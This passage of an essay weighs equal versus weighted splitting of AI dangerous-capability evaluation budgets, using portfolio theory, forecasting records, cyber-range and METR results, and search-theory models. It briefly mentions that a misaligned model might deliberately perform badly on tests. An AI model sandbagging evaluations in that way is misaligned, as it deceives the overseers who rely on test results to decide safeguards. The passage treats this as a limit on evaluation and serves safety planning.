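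Gigerenzer adds that with 50 assets, optimisers would need 500 years of data to beat 1/N. Collins writes in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the story "gets messier" once one reads the academic sources. The 500-year figure comes from the plain optimiser under one set of assumptions about the US market, and the other models and datasets give no such round number.

### Were the optimisers badly used?

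Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, attribute optimisation's poor results to its inputs. They argue that averages over short rolling samples often produce implausible expected returns, and that optimised portfolios usually beat equal ones when the investor starts from simple, more plausible expectations. In 2025 they added that anyone who thinks 1/N beats optimisation must believe that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless. This is too strong, because in the break-even formula the information always has some value, and 1/N wins whenever that value is smaller than N/M, the loss from the errors that come with it.

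Longer samples alone do not seem to be enough. When DeMiguel and colleagues let the estimation period grow over time, so that the optimisers never discarded old data, performance improved only slightly. Kritzman and colleagues have a stronger case if they mean that an investor may know something that is not in the recent price record. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) makes this argument and finds that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising. Such investors also do better when they consider more assets. This qualifies Gigerenzer's second condition, because a long list of options favours 1/N only when the investor has little idea which will do better.

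According to Chen and Cai (2025) in *Optimal vs. Naive Diversification in the Cryptocurrencies Market*, Kirby and Ostdiek (2012) argued that the original contest put optimisation at a disadvantage. When Kirby and Ostdiek set the optimiser's target to the same expected return as the 1/N portfolio, it beat 1/N on most of the same datasets before trading costs. The example of the two identical assets helps show why the target matters. The weights of 635% and −535% have an estimated return of over 14%, compared with 8.5% for an equal split. If the investor had set the target to 8.5%, the optimiser would have produced the equal split.

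Trading costs took away much of that advantage, so Kirby and Ostdiek also proposed two simpler rules, which beat 1/N even after costs. One sets weights from each asset's estimated volatility and the other from its estimated ratio of reward to risk. The volatility rule makes statistical sense because volatility is much easier to estimate than average return. Ten years of monthly data on an asset with a true volatility of 20% give a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points on the volatility, compared with 6.3 points on the mean. Chen and Cai likewise found that most cryptocurrency portfolios that relied only on estimates of volatility and correlation beat 1/N, while those that also used return forecasts did worse than 1/N, even when the forecasts came from a recent deep-learning method.

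### Mixing the two

An investor can combine an optimised portfolio with an equal split. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, put a fraction δ of the weight on the optimised portfolio and the rest on 1/N. The equal split has no variance but is biased, meaning that it is wrong in the same way every time. The optimiser is right on average, but its weights vary from sample to sample. Tu and Zhou prove that the best mixture is strictly better than either portfolio alone, unless 1/N happens to be exactly right. If both portfolios have the same expected loss, mixing them half and half halves that loss.

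In the simple case where only the means are unknown, their formula for the best mixture fits neatly with the break-even length:

δ = M/(M + M*).

An investor with 120 months of data should give the optimiser about 4% of the weight if the break-even point is 3,090 months, and 37% if it is 208 months. So even an investor well short of the break-even point has a reason to depart a little from an equal split.

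In practice the investor has to estimate the best δ, so the proof no longer guarantees a win. But δ is a single number, and the errors in estimating it are usually small. Tu and Zhou simulated 25 assets with 120 months of data, and the 1/N rule earned 3.85% a year after a penalty for risk.

| Optimising rule | Alone | Mixed with 1/N |
|---|---|---|
| Markowitz's formula with estimated inputs | −81.09% | 3.84% |
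| Jorion's rule | −7.85% | 5.79% |
| MacKinlay and Pástor's rule | 1.78% | 1.86% |
| Kan and Zhou's rule | 1.61% | 5.09% |

Every rule improved, and two of the four mixtures clearly beat an equal split (1/N). The plain Markowitz formula had given ruinous results before, but now performed about as well as 1/N.

### Do the improved methods hold up?

Most papers that claim to beat 1/N test their methods on a few well-known datasets. Li (2016), in *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive*, suspected that this choice of data explained much of their success. Li took 13 optimising rules that other researchers had presented as better than 1/N. All 13 beat it on a standard set of 25 portfolios of US shares, grouped by company size and value. Li then formed 6,000 datasets at random from US shares. No rule beat 1/N by a significant margin in more than 10% of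 these datasets, and most did worse than 1/N on average.

This should lower confidence in the replies, including those of Tu and Zhou and of Kirby and Ostdiek, whom Li lists among the researchers trying to beat 1/N. Li's results still leave a role for optimising. The loss from an equal split is larger when expected returns are high and differ widely, when volatility is low, and when correlations are either very high or very low. Li used such features to predict whether 1/N or an optimiser would do better on a given dataset, and a strategy that switched between the two based on those predictions beat either one used alone.

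Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no strategy won on every dataset and measure, and neither longer estimation periods nor less frequent trading changed that. But more strategies beat 1/N in some cases than before, which Gelmini and Uberti attribute to more volatile markets.

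One of their results reverses an original one. On the dataset in the last row of the first table, the plain optimiser had a Sharpe ratio of zero in the draft, against 0.18 for 1/N, but 0.42 against 0.19 in the newer data. An investor who had read the first study would have rejected the better method for those assets. On the industry data, though, the plain optimiser did much worse than 1/N both times.

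### When an equal split is the best choice

So far the case for 1/N has been that the alternatives are worse than they look. An equal split is also what an ideal reasoner would choose in some situations.

Pflug and colleagues (2012) considered an investor who does not trust the estimated distribution of returns. The investor allows for every distribution within some distance of the estimate and picks the portfolio whose worst case is least bad. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)*, cites their result that as this distance grows without limit, the best portfolio becomes 1/N, an equal split across assets. Distrust works like a penalty on concentration, because a portfolio with a large holding in one asset could lose the most if the estimate is wrong. With enough distrust, the penalty outweighs the data, and the investor chooses the equal split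 because it is the least concentrated portfolio. Real investors are seldom that sceptical, so for most of them the result supports moving only part of the way towards 1/N.

Noguer i Alonso also proves, without relying on a worst case, that 1/N is the best portfolio for an investor whose beliefs about the assets are exchangeable. Beliefs are exchangeable if swapping the assets' names would leave those beliefs unchanged. An investor with exchangeable beliefs may think that some assets will do much better than others, but has no idea which.

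If an investor's beliefs about two assets are exchangeable, a 70/30 split between them is exactly as good as a 30/70 split. An investor who dislikes risk finds the average of two equally good portfolios at least as good as either, and the average of these two is 50/50. The same reasoning works for any starting split and any number of assets.

The result takes the list of assets as given, and it no longer holds once the investor knows of a relevant difference between them. Suppose the investor knows each asset's volatility, and beliefs are exchangeable only after adjusting for it. The best weights are then inversely proportional to volatility. If one asset has a volatility of 10% and the other 20%, the first should get two thirds of the money. Knowing one relevant fact about each asset is therefore enough to justify an unequal split.

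Exact symmetry almost never holds, but small departures from it reduce performance very little. Noguer i Alonso shows that, for small distances from the case where 1/N is optimal, the loss in squared Sharpe ratio grows with the square of the distance. Suppose two uncorrelated assets each have a standard deviation of 20%. If both have a mean return of 8%, an equal split is best. If the means are 9% and 7%, an equal split loses less than 1% of the maximum Sharpe ratio. The loss is 3% for means of 10% and 6%, and about 11% for means of 12% and 4%. Even an investor who could estimate these gaps perfectly would gain little by adjusting for the smaller ones, and estimation error can easily outweigh that gain.

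A long list of assets can also bring an equal split close to the best portfolio. Yuan and Zhou, in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive, and How to Beat It?*, prove that the 1/N rule becomes optimal as the number of assets grows, provided that one common factor drives them all and the rest of their risk averages out. In simulations by DeMiguel and colleagues, the best possible Sharpe ratio stayed at 0.148, while an equal split reached 0.136 with 10 assets, 0.145 with 25 and 0.147 with 50. As the gap closed, the data that the plain optimiser would need to beat the equal split rose from about 3,000 months to 158,000. The equal split does well because it earns the average of all the returns, so the chance gains and losses of individual assets cancel out.

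Noguer i Alonso points to a standard statistical test from 1989 that investors can use to check whether 1/N suits a particular set of assets. They compare each asset's returns with those of the equal portfolio to find any extra return that the asset's movements with that portfolio do not explain. If no asset has any, the equal portfolio already has the highest possible Sharpe ratio.

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, offer a simpler check when the only goal is to minimise variance. Equal weights are best when every row of the covariance table has the same total, because each item then contributes equally to the overall risk. They used this condition to blend equal and optimised weights on 13 forecasts of US share returns. For one-month horizons, the blend was close to an equal split and forecast better than either equal or optimised weights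 alone. For horizons of one or two years, optimised weights did better. The overall gains shrank when they extended the data to 2024.

Both checks share the optimisers' weakness of relying on estimates from past data. With a short record, the 1989 test will often miss a real difference between assets, and the row totals of an estimated covariance table will differ by chance even when the true totals are equal. Investors with little data, who have the most reason to consider 1/N, are therefore also the least able to confirm that it is right for them.

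## Does evaluation planning meet the conditions that favour 1/N?

Gigerenzer argues that 1/N does best when outcomes are hard to predict, there are many options and there is little past data. An evaluation planner certainly has little past data. The other two conditions hold only in part. Some dangerous abilities have surprised nearly everyone who forecast them, but others have grown at a fairly steady rate. A planner has many benchmarks to choose from but only a few domains.

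### Forecasts and outcomes in biology

Biology has the clearest record of forecasts that researchers can compare with outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a track record of accurate predictions). Most participants expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

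Forecasts in a later survey erred in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial of novices. The table shows the median forecast of how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
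| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups expected more success than the trial found. The virologists, who know the most about laboratory work, made the largest errors, though the groups are too small to support strong conclusions about the differences between them.

These two errors matter more to a planner together than either does alone. If forecasters had underestimated every ability by the same amount, a planner could still have used their forecasts to rank the options. But someone who divided a biology budget according to these forecasts would have spent heavily on novice trials, where AI gave no clear benefit, and little on the virology test, which seemed years from mattering. Predictive uncertainty favours an equal split when planners can't tell which option deserves more, as was the case here.

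Forecasts of general AI progress have a mixed record, with better results over short periods. In a tournament that began in 2022, participants greatly underestimated the scores models would achieve on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress most, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. However, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecasts in a survey were about right on benchmarks for 2025.

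Some forecasts for 2025 were too high. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, predicted that the best model would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the actual score at 74.5%, only 2.5 points above the prediction's starting point of 72%. Still, planners usually need to forecast only a few months ahead, so the 2025 results are more relevant than forecasts about the 2030s.

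### A surprise in cyber

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network. The institute then built a series of harder ranges, the hardest of which was Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

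Twelve successes in 12 independent runs put the 95% lower confidence bound on a model's success rate at about 78%. The next models to try Zero Energy after Sol almost always succeeded, but a planner who had seen only Sol's results might reasonably have expected only failures for a while and cut Zero Energy's share of the budget.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats, besides the fact that the models' safeguards were off:

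- Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI was responding to the attack.
- AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines had only the security updates available before September 2026.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.
- The models had one narrow goal, which was to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password.
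- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

These are good reasons not to conclude that Astra could break into most large companies. They do less to explain the difference between the models, since Sol presumably faced the same network and faulty router. AISI also thinks a larger budget, better tools or human guidance could improve on these results.

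Astra's improvement was uneven across other cyber tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with Sol on challenges in real software and hardware, which the company sorts by difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the testers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to what a model would solve.

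Developers hope that weaker "precursor" abilities will appear before dangerous ones and give them time to react. Barnett and Thiergart object that a precursor might appear at the same time as the dangerous ability, or that both might appear between two rounds of tests. In this case there was some warning, because Mythos Preview completed the easier range about seven months before AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on the harder one. A planner who responded by moving money into cyber would have been right. But the warning was little help in predicting how soon a model would complete Zero Energy.

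### Steady growth on software tasks

METR's measurements make AI progress look much more regular. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

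A planner could use this trend to guess what the next model can do, at least if testers keep giving models similar token budgets. But the growth rate has changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that on the original set of tasks, horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, they would grow a little more than threefold in a year, compared with tenfold at the new rate.

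Even specialists find it hard to tell which rate to use. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, a new model's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that the prediction was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours instead. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is much closer to Cotra's original forecast. The comparison is loose, because METR had moved to harder tasks by then, and the February estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

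The rate of growth is easier to measure than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would make it hard to tell whether the next model will cross a fixed threshold. It equals more than four months of progress at the current rate, and only 11 weeks separated GPT-6 Astra from its successor.

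A smooth trend in hours can also hide uneven progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how task difficulty for AI varies with length. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily after that. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours was therefore a much bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases.

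AISI's surprise can be consistent with METR's trend, likely because a small improvement in reliability makes a large difference on a long task. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model must get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack in about 1% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 99% of the time completes it in about 82%. Real attackers can recover from mistakes, so the calculation is too simple, but it shows how steady progress could produce a sudden change in the results of a cyber range. The planner might forecast the underlying ability well and still be wrong about when the model will pass a particular test.

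The trend is also a better guide to some domains than to others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on these areas, and a computer can check the answers, which makes training easier. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. Cyberattack and self-improvement have much in common with software work, so METR's trend is of some use to planners there. It is much less useful for predicting whether a novice can grow a virus or whether a model can manipulate voters.

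Performance on real work may also lag behind benchmark results. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated time horizon, or length of task that models can complete, is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI defines its Critical cyber threshold in terms of attacks on real systems, so a planner could predict the next benchmark score accurately and still misjudge how close the model is to that threshold.

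Gigerenzer's first condition therefore holds well for biology, where forecasts have been both too high and too low, and less well for software-related domains. Even in those domains, the planner knows more about how fast ability is growing than about which model will cross a threshold.

### Harm is uncertain, but cost much less so

Whether a model will cross a threshold is separate from how much harm would follow. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, participants estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

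More testing might narrow this range less than a planner would hope. When 65 of the participants learned the results of Active Site's trial and saw one another's forecasts, their forecasts moved closer together, but the median only fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half of them did not change their estimate of the risk.

Harm also depends on precautions unrelated to the model's abilities. In the earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. With better protection against model misuse and mandatory screening of DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. A planner who weighted domains by expected harm would also have to predict what governments and DNA suppliers will do.

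Uncertainty about harm favours an equal split if the planner cannot say which domain is worse. But a planner may have no idea whether a biological attack would kill thousands or millions and still be confident that it would do more damage than a manipulation campaign. The 200-fold range comes from a single domain, and mistakes that affect every domain in the same way cancel out when the planner compares them. So uncertainty about harm makes it hard to set precise weights, but it does not always justify equal ones.

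Test costs are much easier to predict. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates the cost of measuring human performance on 50 new 32-hour tasks. With two people attempting each task, this would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and cost more than a million dollars. A planner can make this estimate before anyone has written a task.

The cost of running a model varies more, but within limits. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took just over five hours and cost about $50, less than a third of the median cost. An error of that size is small compared with the 200-fold disagreement about harm. A planner who knows only what each test costs has a reason to split the budget unequally, much as an investor who knows only each asset's volatility has a reason to choose unequal weights.

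### Many benchmarks, few domains

OpenAI tracks three categories of danger and the EU's code requires developers to assess four risks, but OpenAI listed 21 evaluations for GPT-6 Astra. Under the break-even formula from finance, the data an optimiser needs to match 1/N are proportional to the number of options, if the potential gain stays the same. As a rough estimate, choosing weights for 21 evaluations would therefore take seven times as much data as choosing weights for three categories.

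With three or four options, 1/N has little advantage. In the experiment by DeMiguel and colleagues, the plain optimiser came closest to matching an equal split on the dataset with only three assets. A planner can also ask experts about each domain instead of relying only on past results. So a planner with a good reason to split the budget unequally across domains should probably do so.

The case for 1/N is stronger within a domain, where there are more tests and less reason to prefer one over another. Sol outscored the otherwise stronger Astra on one external biology benchmark and on a test of protein binding. Few planners would have known in advance to give those two tests more runs.

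A count of benchmarks exaggerates the number of options, because some need so few resources that the planner can run them in full without taking anything from the others. OpenAI's set of 60 multiple-choice biology questions, for example, uses barely any of the budget needed for an attack on a real browser that lasts more than a day. Only the expensive tests need to share a limited budget, and a developer with 20 benchmarks might have just a few of those.

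### A short record, from tests that keep changing

Investors in the original experiment estimated their weights from 120 months of returns. A developer that released a major model every 11 weeks would take about 25 years to test 120 of them. Planners can also learn from other developers' models, but this adds only a limited number of observations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, and few organisations have tested more.

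The results are also hard to combine. A share's return in 1990 can be compared directly with its return today, but a score on a retired benchmark may be a poor guide to performance on its replacement. Only one of OpenAI's four self-improvement tests remained after nine months of changes. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, it did not re-estimate horizons for models from before 2023, and it found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

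### Why nobody can repeat the investment experiment

A shortage of data weakens every alternative to 1/N, because the alternatives rely on past results. In evaluation, the shortage also leaves 1/N itself untested, whereas the finance researchers could test it on decades of returns, even though they gave each optimiser only ten years at a time.

DeMiguel and colleagues could test portfolios that nobody had owned because market prices are available whether or not anyone follows a particular strategy. They used an out-of-sample test, which scored the portfolios on returns that came after the data used to set the weights.

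If a developer gave a benchmark 20 runs and an equal split would have given it 100, an evaluation planner cannot look up what the other 80 would have shown. Researchers could get around this by testing a few models far more heavily than usual, then drawing smaller samples from the results to see what each split would have revealed. No one appears to have published such a study.

One limit of this approach is that the sampled results can separate good allocations from bad ones only on tests that somebody thought to include, and only where a model succeeds some of the time. On the Zero Energy range, any budget split that allowed at least one completed run would have detected the ability in both Astra models, but no split would have detected it in Sol, at least among the runs that AISI made.

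The planner also has nothing like a return to measure. An investor can see from next month's prices how much each portfolio made, but a planner is trying to avoid missing dangers, and a missed danger looks the same in the results as a safe model. Barnett and Thiergart add that a misaligned model might deliberately do badly on a test, so even heavy testing of a model may not give a correct answer to judge the allocations against.

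Testers sometimes learn later that an evaluation missed an ability, as when another team got GPT-4 Turbo to exploit most of the software flaws it had seemed unable to exploit. But the record of these misses is biased, because testers are more likely to find them in domains where they keep looking. A domain that has received little money may therefore appear to have had few misses.

Waiting for actual harm would not provide a usable score either. If the annual risk of a major human-caused outbreak is 0.3%, one would happen on average about every 330 years, and most would probably have nothing to do with how a developer had divided its evaluation budget. When testing finds a danger in time, the developer can add safeguards or hold the model back, which prevents the harm that would have proved the planner right.

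## What changes when the aim is to find a danger rather than earn a return?

The 1/N rule did well in finance partly because small forecast errors led to ruinous bets under rival methods. An evaluation planner divides money to find out whether a model is dangerous, and giving more to the more dangerous domains cannot go wrong in that way. The alternative to 1/N is therefore stronger in evaluation than it was in finance.

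### How testing differs from investing

A test produces only information, which has value if it could change what the developer does, whereas shares earn a return whatever the investor does next. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and runs tests that would reveal the ability 86% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. That result matters if the developer would add safeguards at 20% but not at 3%, but it is of little use for this release if the developer would add them in either case.

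Testing also has diminishing returns, whereas doubling a financial holding doubles the gain or loss on it. If a model shows a dangerous ability in one run out of 50, the first 50 runs have a 64% chance of revealing it, and the next 50 raise that chance by only 23 percentage points.

A planner also cannot hedge. Testing has no equivalent of a short position, and finding a danger in cyber does not make up for missing one in biology.

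Missing a danger is also worse than raising a false alarm. A miss could lead to many deaths, while a false alarm usually means a delayed release or safeguards that get in the way of legitimate users. Ecologists who survey land for invasive species face a similar imbalance, because an overlooked weed spreads and costs far more to remove later. In *Optimal surveillance strategy for invasive species management when surveys stop after detection*, Guillera-Arroita, Hauser and McCarthy (2014) considered cases where each miss adds 10 to 50 times the cost of a unit of survey effort.

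This imbalance is a good reason for a larger budget, but it doesn't settle how to divide a fixed one. If misses are ten times as harmful as the planner thought in every domain, the relative importance of the domains stays the same. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues note that when surveyors have a tight budget and fix each site's effort in advance, the best division depends only on the relative probabilities and benefits. The absolute values matter for choosing the total. In one of their examples with no budget limit, underestimating every site's probability by 40% led to costs 14% above the minimum, and underestimating by 70% led to costs 69% above it.

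### A model from search theory

Search theory offers a simple way to combine most of these features. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces it to a US Navy group that looked for enemy submarines in the Second World War. The mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out how to distribute a limited search effort and completed a series of papers on the subject with *The Theory of Search* (1957). The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) explains how rescuers use the same ideas to look for people lost at sea.

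In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) describes the basic search problem as dividing a given amount of effort to maximise the chance of finding an object. In evaluation, the places to search are domains. Unlike a single lost object, dangers can be in several domains or none, so the planner instead minimises the total harm expected from missed dangers.

Each domain i has a weight w_i, which is the chance that the danger is there multiplied by the harm if testers miss it. If the planner spends x_i on the domain, the chance of missing a danger that is there is exp(−a_i x_i). The number a_i measures how quickly spending reveals the danger. For a cyber range that costs $168 a run, and a danger that appears in one run out of 50, every $8,300 or so cuts the chance of a miss to 37% of what it was. The planner wants to minimise

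w₁ exp(−a₁x₁) + w₂ exp(−a₂x₂) + … + w_N exp(−a_N x_N).

Iida (1984) used a similar model, with a separate detection rate and reward for each box that might hold the target. In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) derive a formula for AI evaluations in which the chance of missing that an AI model has crossed a threshold falls exponentially as tests become more sensitive. They based the formula on assumptions about testing and did not fit it to results, so it is a reasonable starting point that still needs measurement to confirm it.

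An extra unit of spending in domain i lowers the expected loss by w_i a_i exp(−a_i x_i). Hong's earlier paper, *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023), calls this kind of quantity a rate of return. The planner should keep adding money wherever the rate is highest, until it is the same in every domain that gets any. If domains i and j have the same a, this means that

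w_i exp(−a x_i) = w_j exp(−a x_j).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the best gap in spending:

x_i − x_j = ln(w_i/w_j)/a.

The planner therefore needs to know only the ratio of the weights, and spending changes slowly with that ratio. With a = 1, a domain ten times as important as another gets 2.3 more units, and one 100 times as important gets 4.6 more.

When two domains both receive money, the gap between their best allocations is a fixed sum, so it becomes a smaller share of the budget as the budget grows. If one domain is ten times as important as the other, the best split of 40 units is 53% to 47%, but a budget of 2.3 units or less should all go to the more important domain. Hong finds the same cut-off for a two-way split. Guillera-Arroita and colleagues likewise find that a small budget should go only to the top-ranked sites, using a ranking equivalent to w_i a_i, the weight multiplied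 by the ease of detection. Diminishing returns therefore favour spreading money only after the planner has used up the best opportunities.

### Why extreme bets do not arise

In DeMiguel and colleagues' example of two identical assets, a one-point error in an estimated return led the investor to put 635% of the portfolio in one asset and −535% in the other. A planner who made the same mistake about two equally dangerous domains would give one a weight of 9 and the other 8. With a = 1 and four units to spend, the planner would spend ln(9/8), or about 0.12 units, more on the first domain than on the second. That splits the budget 51.5% to 48.5%, and the expected loss is less than 0.2% above the minimum.

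A planner cannot fund a bet with short positions as the investor can, and each extra unit of budget spent on a domain achieves less than the one before. Even a planner with mistaken weights therefore soon has a reason to spend elsewhere. The worst possible split is also no worse than running no tests, whereas an investor who follows the plain formula can do far worse than one who keeps the money in a safe deposit.

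These are reasons to expect weighted splits to do better against 1/N in evaluation than in finance, but they don't guarantee that weighted splits will beat 1/N. Even without short positions, the plain investment optimiser trailed 1/N on average. A planner's estimates may also be much worse than an investor's. The middle half of forecasts for a major human-caused outbreak covered a 200-fold range. If the ratio between two domains' weights were wrong by that much, the gap in spending between them would be off by 5.3 units, more than the whole budget of four in the example above.

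### When one domain matters ten times as much

Suppose two domains have weights of 10 and 1, a is 1 in both, and the planner again has four units. The best gap between their allocations is ln 10, or 2.30 units.

| Split | Spending, weight 10 | Spending, weight 1 | Expected weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 0 | 0 | 11.00 |
| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 1.49 |
| Best tilt | 3.15 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
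| Best tilt, wrong way round | 0.85 | 3.15 | 4.32 |
| Everything on the more important domain | 4 | 0 | 1.18 |
| Everything on the less important domain | 0 | 4 | 10.02 |

The best unequal split cuts the loss by more than 40% compared with an equal split. Even spending everything on the more important domain is better than splitting equally. But a planner who favors the wrong domain incurs almost three times the loss of an equal split.

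If q is the planner's chance of being right about which domain matters more, the full tilt has an expected loss of 0.86q + 4.32(1 − q). This is below 1.49 only if q is more than about 82%.

A less confident planner can favour one domain by a smaller amount. At 70% confidence, the favoured domain has an expected weight of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, and the other has 3.7. The best gap is ln(7.3/3.7), or 0.68 units, so the planner spends 2.34 units on the favoured domain and 1.66 on the other. This cuts the expected loss by about 6% compared with an equal split. The table shows how the best gap depends on confidence. An equal split has an expected loss of 1.49 in every row.

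| Confidence in the direction | Best gap in spending | Expected loss with that gap | Expected loss with the full tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.49 | 2.59 |
| 70% | 0.68 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| 82% | 1.16 | 1.27 | 1.48 |
| 90% | 1.57 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 2.30 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

So any real reason to favour one domain justifies some tilt, as Tu and Zhou also found for portfolios. A gain of 6% is small, though, and a planner might reasonably give it up to avoid weeks of argument about the weights. At 82% confidence, a planner gains almost nothing by making the full tilt, which treats the best guess as certain, but gains about 15% by making half of it.

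### How accurate do the weights have to be?

In the two-domain example, the planner knew the size of the difference but not its direction. More often, a planner has a rough idea of both. If the planner's ratio of the weights is wrong by a factor of r, and both domains still get some money, the loss is (√r + 1/√r)/2 times the minimum. The loss is 6% above the minimum for an error by a factor of two, 15% for a factor of three and 74% for a factor of ten. An equal split is equivalent to guessing that the ratio is one, so its loss is 74% above the minimum when the true ratio is ten.

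The same reasoning gives a break-even rule for any number of equally testable domains. Let τ² be the variance of the true log weights, and σ² the variance of the errors in the planner's estimates of them. If the log weights and errors are roughly normal and every domain gets some money, following the estimates beats an equal split when σ² is smaller than τ². The planner does even better by moving only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the way from the equal split to the estimated one.

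Suppose the true weights typically differ from their average by a factor of three. If the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, the planner should move about 72% of the way from an equal split to the estimated weights. If they are typically off by a factor of five, following them fully is worse than an equal split, and the planner should move only about 32% of the way.

This rule does not include the number of domains. In the finance formula, a longer list of assets favoured 1/N, but here each extra domain adds both an estimate that could be wrong and another chance to gain from a good one. A longer list therefore doesn't favour 1/N by itself, at least until the budget is too small to fund work in every domain.

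Planners also have to combine the views of experts who disagree. They can average the experts' probabilities and make one plan, or make a plan for each expert and average the plans. Judged by the planner's own combined beliefs, averaging the probabilities always does at least as well. But Hong shows that averaging the plans can have a better chance of finding the target, depending on where the target is. Averaging the plans gives extra influence to an expert who is nearly certain, which helps if that expert is right and hurts otherwise. Hong also proves that no planner can be sure of choosing the best plan without knowing where the target is.

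### Planning for the worst case

A planner who doesn't trust any estimate of where the danger lies can try to make the worst case as mild as possible. If a miss would be equally harmful in every domain, this means minimising the highest chance of a miss. Whenever one domain has a higher chance of a miss than another, the planner can lower the maximum by moving money into it. The process ends when the chance is the same everywhere, so a_i x_i must be equal for all domains. With a total budget B, spending is

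x_i = B(1/a_i)/(1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/a_N).

Equal assurance requires more spending where dangers are harder to find, so it matches equal spending only if all domains are equally easy to test. Noguer i Alonso notes that in finance, an investor with unlimited distrust of the estimates ends up splitting the money equally (1/N). An equally distrustful evaluation planner ends up with equal assurance instead, because a dollar buys different amounts of detection in different domains.

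The planner in the earlier example has $16,900 to split between an automated task that costs $1 per run and a cyber range that costs $168 per run. One danger appears in one out of 1,000 runs of the automated task, and another appears in one out of 50 runs of the cyber range. If the two dangers have equal weights, the planner could also choose the split that minimises the expected loss. The figures in the table include fractional runs, although runs must be bought whole.

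| Rule | Spending, automated task | Spending, cyber range | Chance of a miss, automated task | Chance of a miss, cyber range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | $8,450 | $8,450 | 0.02% | 36% |
| Least expected loss | $3,700 | $13,200 | 2.5% | 20% |
| Equal assurance | $1,810 | $15,090 | 16% | 16% |

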